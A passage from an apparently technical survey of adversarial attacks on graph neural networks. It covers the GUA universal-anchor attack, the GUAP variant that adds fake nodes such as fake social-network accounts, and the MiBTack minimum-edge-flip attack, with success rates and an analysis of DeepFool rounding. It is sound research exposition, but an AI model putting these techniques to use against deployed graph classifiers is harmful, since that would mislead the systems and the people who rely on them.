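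3. Rescale p to a fixed Euclidean length ξ and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
4. After each pass through the training nodes, set every entry above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.
5. Stop when p changes the predictions for 90% of the training nodes, or after 100 passes.

Clipping was essential. Without it, some entries of p become strongly negative and take up most of the fixed length. For example, if one entry is −10 and five are 0.9, rescaling to a length of 4 shrinks the 0.9s to about 0.35, and rounding then sets them to zero. In some runs without clipping, the success rate fell to zero.

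The length ξ limits the number of anchors only indirectly. An entry must exceed 0.5 to survive, so p can hold fewer than 4ξ² anchors, or 64 for ξ = 4. With that setting GUA found 7.9 anchors on average on Cora and 7.7 on Citeseer. For the denser political blogs, Zang and colleagues used ξ = 8 and got 26.6. In the table, the attacks get about the same number of edge flips per target, and success means that the GCN's prediction changed:

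| Attack | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) | Political blogs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUA | 84.2 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| Most confidently classified nodes of one class | 79.6 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| Random nodes of one class | 62.6 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| Random nodes | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| FGA, new flips for each target | 89.7 | 84.8 | 57.7 |
| Nettack, new flips for each target | 86.1 | 77.1 | 76.9 |

DeepFool contributes less here than the first row suggests. Simply choosing as anchors the nodes that the GCN assigns most confidently to one class comes within 4 to 7 points of GUA. The anchors that GUA finds nearly always share a class too. On Cora, GUA changed the prediction for 96.5% of the nodes outside the anchors' class and for none inside it. Of the successful attacks, 99.9% moved the target into that class. The attack gives the target eight new neighbours from a single class, which outweigh the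 four or so that an average Cora paper already has.

GUA's result on the political blogs was weaker partly because the blogs have only two classes and all the anchors belonged to one of them. If GUA can't move nodes that are already in the anchors' class, it can succeed on only about half of the blogs, however many anchors it uses. Success did level off at 52.3% when Zang and colleagues increased ξ. They attribute the weaker result to the network's density, which also matters, since FGA did worse on the blogs than on Cora even with flips tailored to each target.

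The anchors also transferred to other models. On Cora, the same flips changed 85.2% of a graph attention network's predictions and 85.8% of DeepWalk's. On the political blogs, the figures were 38.9% and 33.2%.

### How rounding can erase a minimal step

Rounding DeepFool's weights to get the final graph can undo the attack, as the worked step from the beginning of this section shows. Suppose a target node has a score of 2, and the gradient of that score with respect to the weights of two existing links is (3, 4). DeepFool lowers the weights by 0.24 and 0.32, to 0.76 and 0.68, and the score reaches zero. Rounding at 0.5 returns both weights to 1, which restores the original graph and the score of 2, even though deleting either link would have changed the class, with a score of −1 or −2.

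This happens because DeepFool measures the size of a change by its Euclidean length, which favors spreading the change over many entries. The more candidate links there are, the less each one changes. With 100 links that each have a gradient of 1, bringing a score of 2 to zero takes a change of only 0.02 per link. A graph attacker instead needs to concentrate the change on as few links as possible.

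GUA avoids this problem partly because it doesn't round after each target. It adds up the steps from many training nodes, and since those steps favour the same class of anchors, some entries grow past 0.5. Rescaling also helps, because Zang and colleagues define it as setting the length of p to exactly ξ, which lengthens short vectors as well as shortening long ones. For ξ = 4, (0.24, 0.32) would become (2.4, 3.2) and then be clipped to (1, 1). Their formulas also apply DeepFool to the probabilities after the softmax. If their code does the same, nodes classified with high confidence produce oversized steps, which are less likely to be rounded to zero.

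### Anchors that the attacker adds

GUA needs control over existing nodes, which an attacker may not have. A follow-up, *GUAP* (Zang, Chen and Yuan, 2023), adds new nodes to the graph, such as fake accounts in a social network. The attack gives them random features modelled on those of real nodes, learns which links they should have, and flips all the links between them and the target. It uses the same DeepFool step as GUA to change the target's class. After each one, it takes a gradient step that lowers the loss on the other training nodes, to keep their predictions unchanged.

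With 29 new nodes on Cora, GUAP changed 91.4% of the predictions, compared with 86.5% for GUA with 29 anchors. Success fell to 58.3% when the attacker linked the new nodes to the rest of the graph at random, and to 28.3% without those links. Predictions for other nodes hardly changed, and overall accuracy changed by 0.1 points. On the political blogs, GUAP reached 51.1%, about the same maximum as GUA. The attack is still conspicuous at the target, because a paper with about four links would gain up to 29 more, all to new nodes.

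### The fewest whole edges

DeepFool's question makes sense on a graph without any fractional answer: how few edge flips change the prediction for a node? Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, search for that number directly. Their attack, MiBTack, considers only the target's own links and adjusts the number of flips as it goes:

1. Take one gradient step towards each wrong class, and start in the direction that lowers the attack loss most.
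2. Update the relaxed flips by gradient descent and keep only as many nonzero values as the current budget allows.
3. Turn every nonzero value into a whole flip and test the resulting graph.
4. If the model now misclassifies the node, cut the budget by at least one flip. If not, raise it by at least one. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 rounds every remaining value up, however small, so it keeps weak but useful flips that a threshold of 0.5 would remove. The test also runs on a graph of whole edges, so the attack never counts a success that depends on fractional edges. Unlike DeepFool, the attack uses the true class in its loss.

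Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 nodes in each network and made a GCN misclassify all of them. This took 330 flips on Cora (1.3 per node) and 1,961 on the political blogs (7.8 per node). A greedy version that adds one flip at a time took 385 and 2,038, so searching over combinations reduced the number of flips by 14% on Cora and 4% on the blogs.

GUA's universal set of anchors needed more flips than attacks that choose flips for each node, and it succeeded less often. On Cora, it used six times as many flips per node and still missed a sixth of its targets. On the political blogs, its 26.6 flips changed fewer than half of the predictions, while an average of 7.8 flips chosen for each blog fooled the GCN every time.
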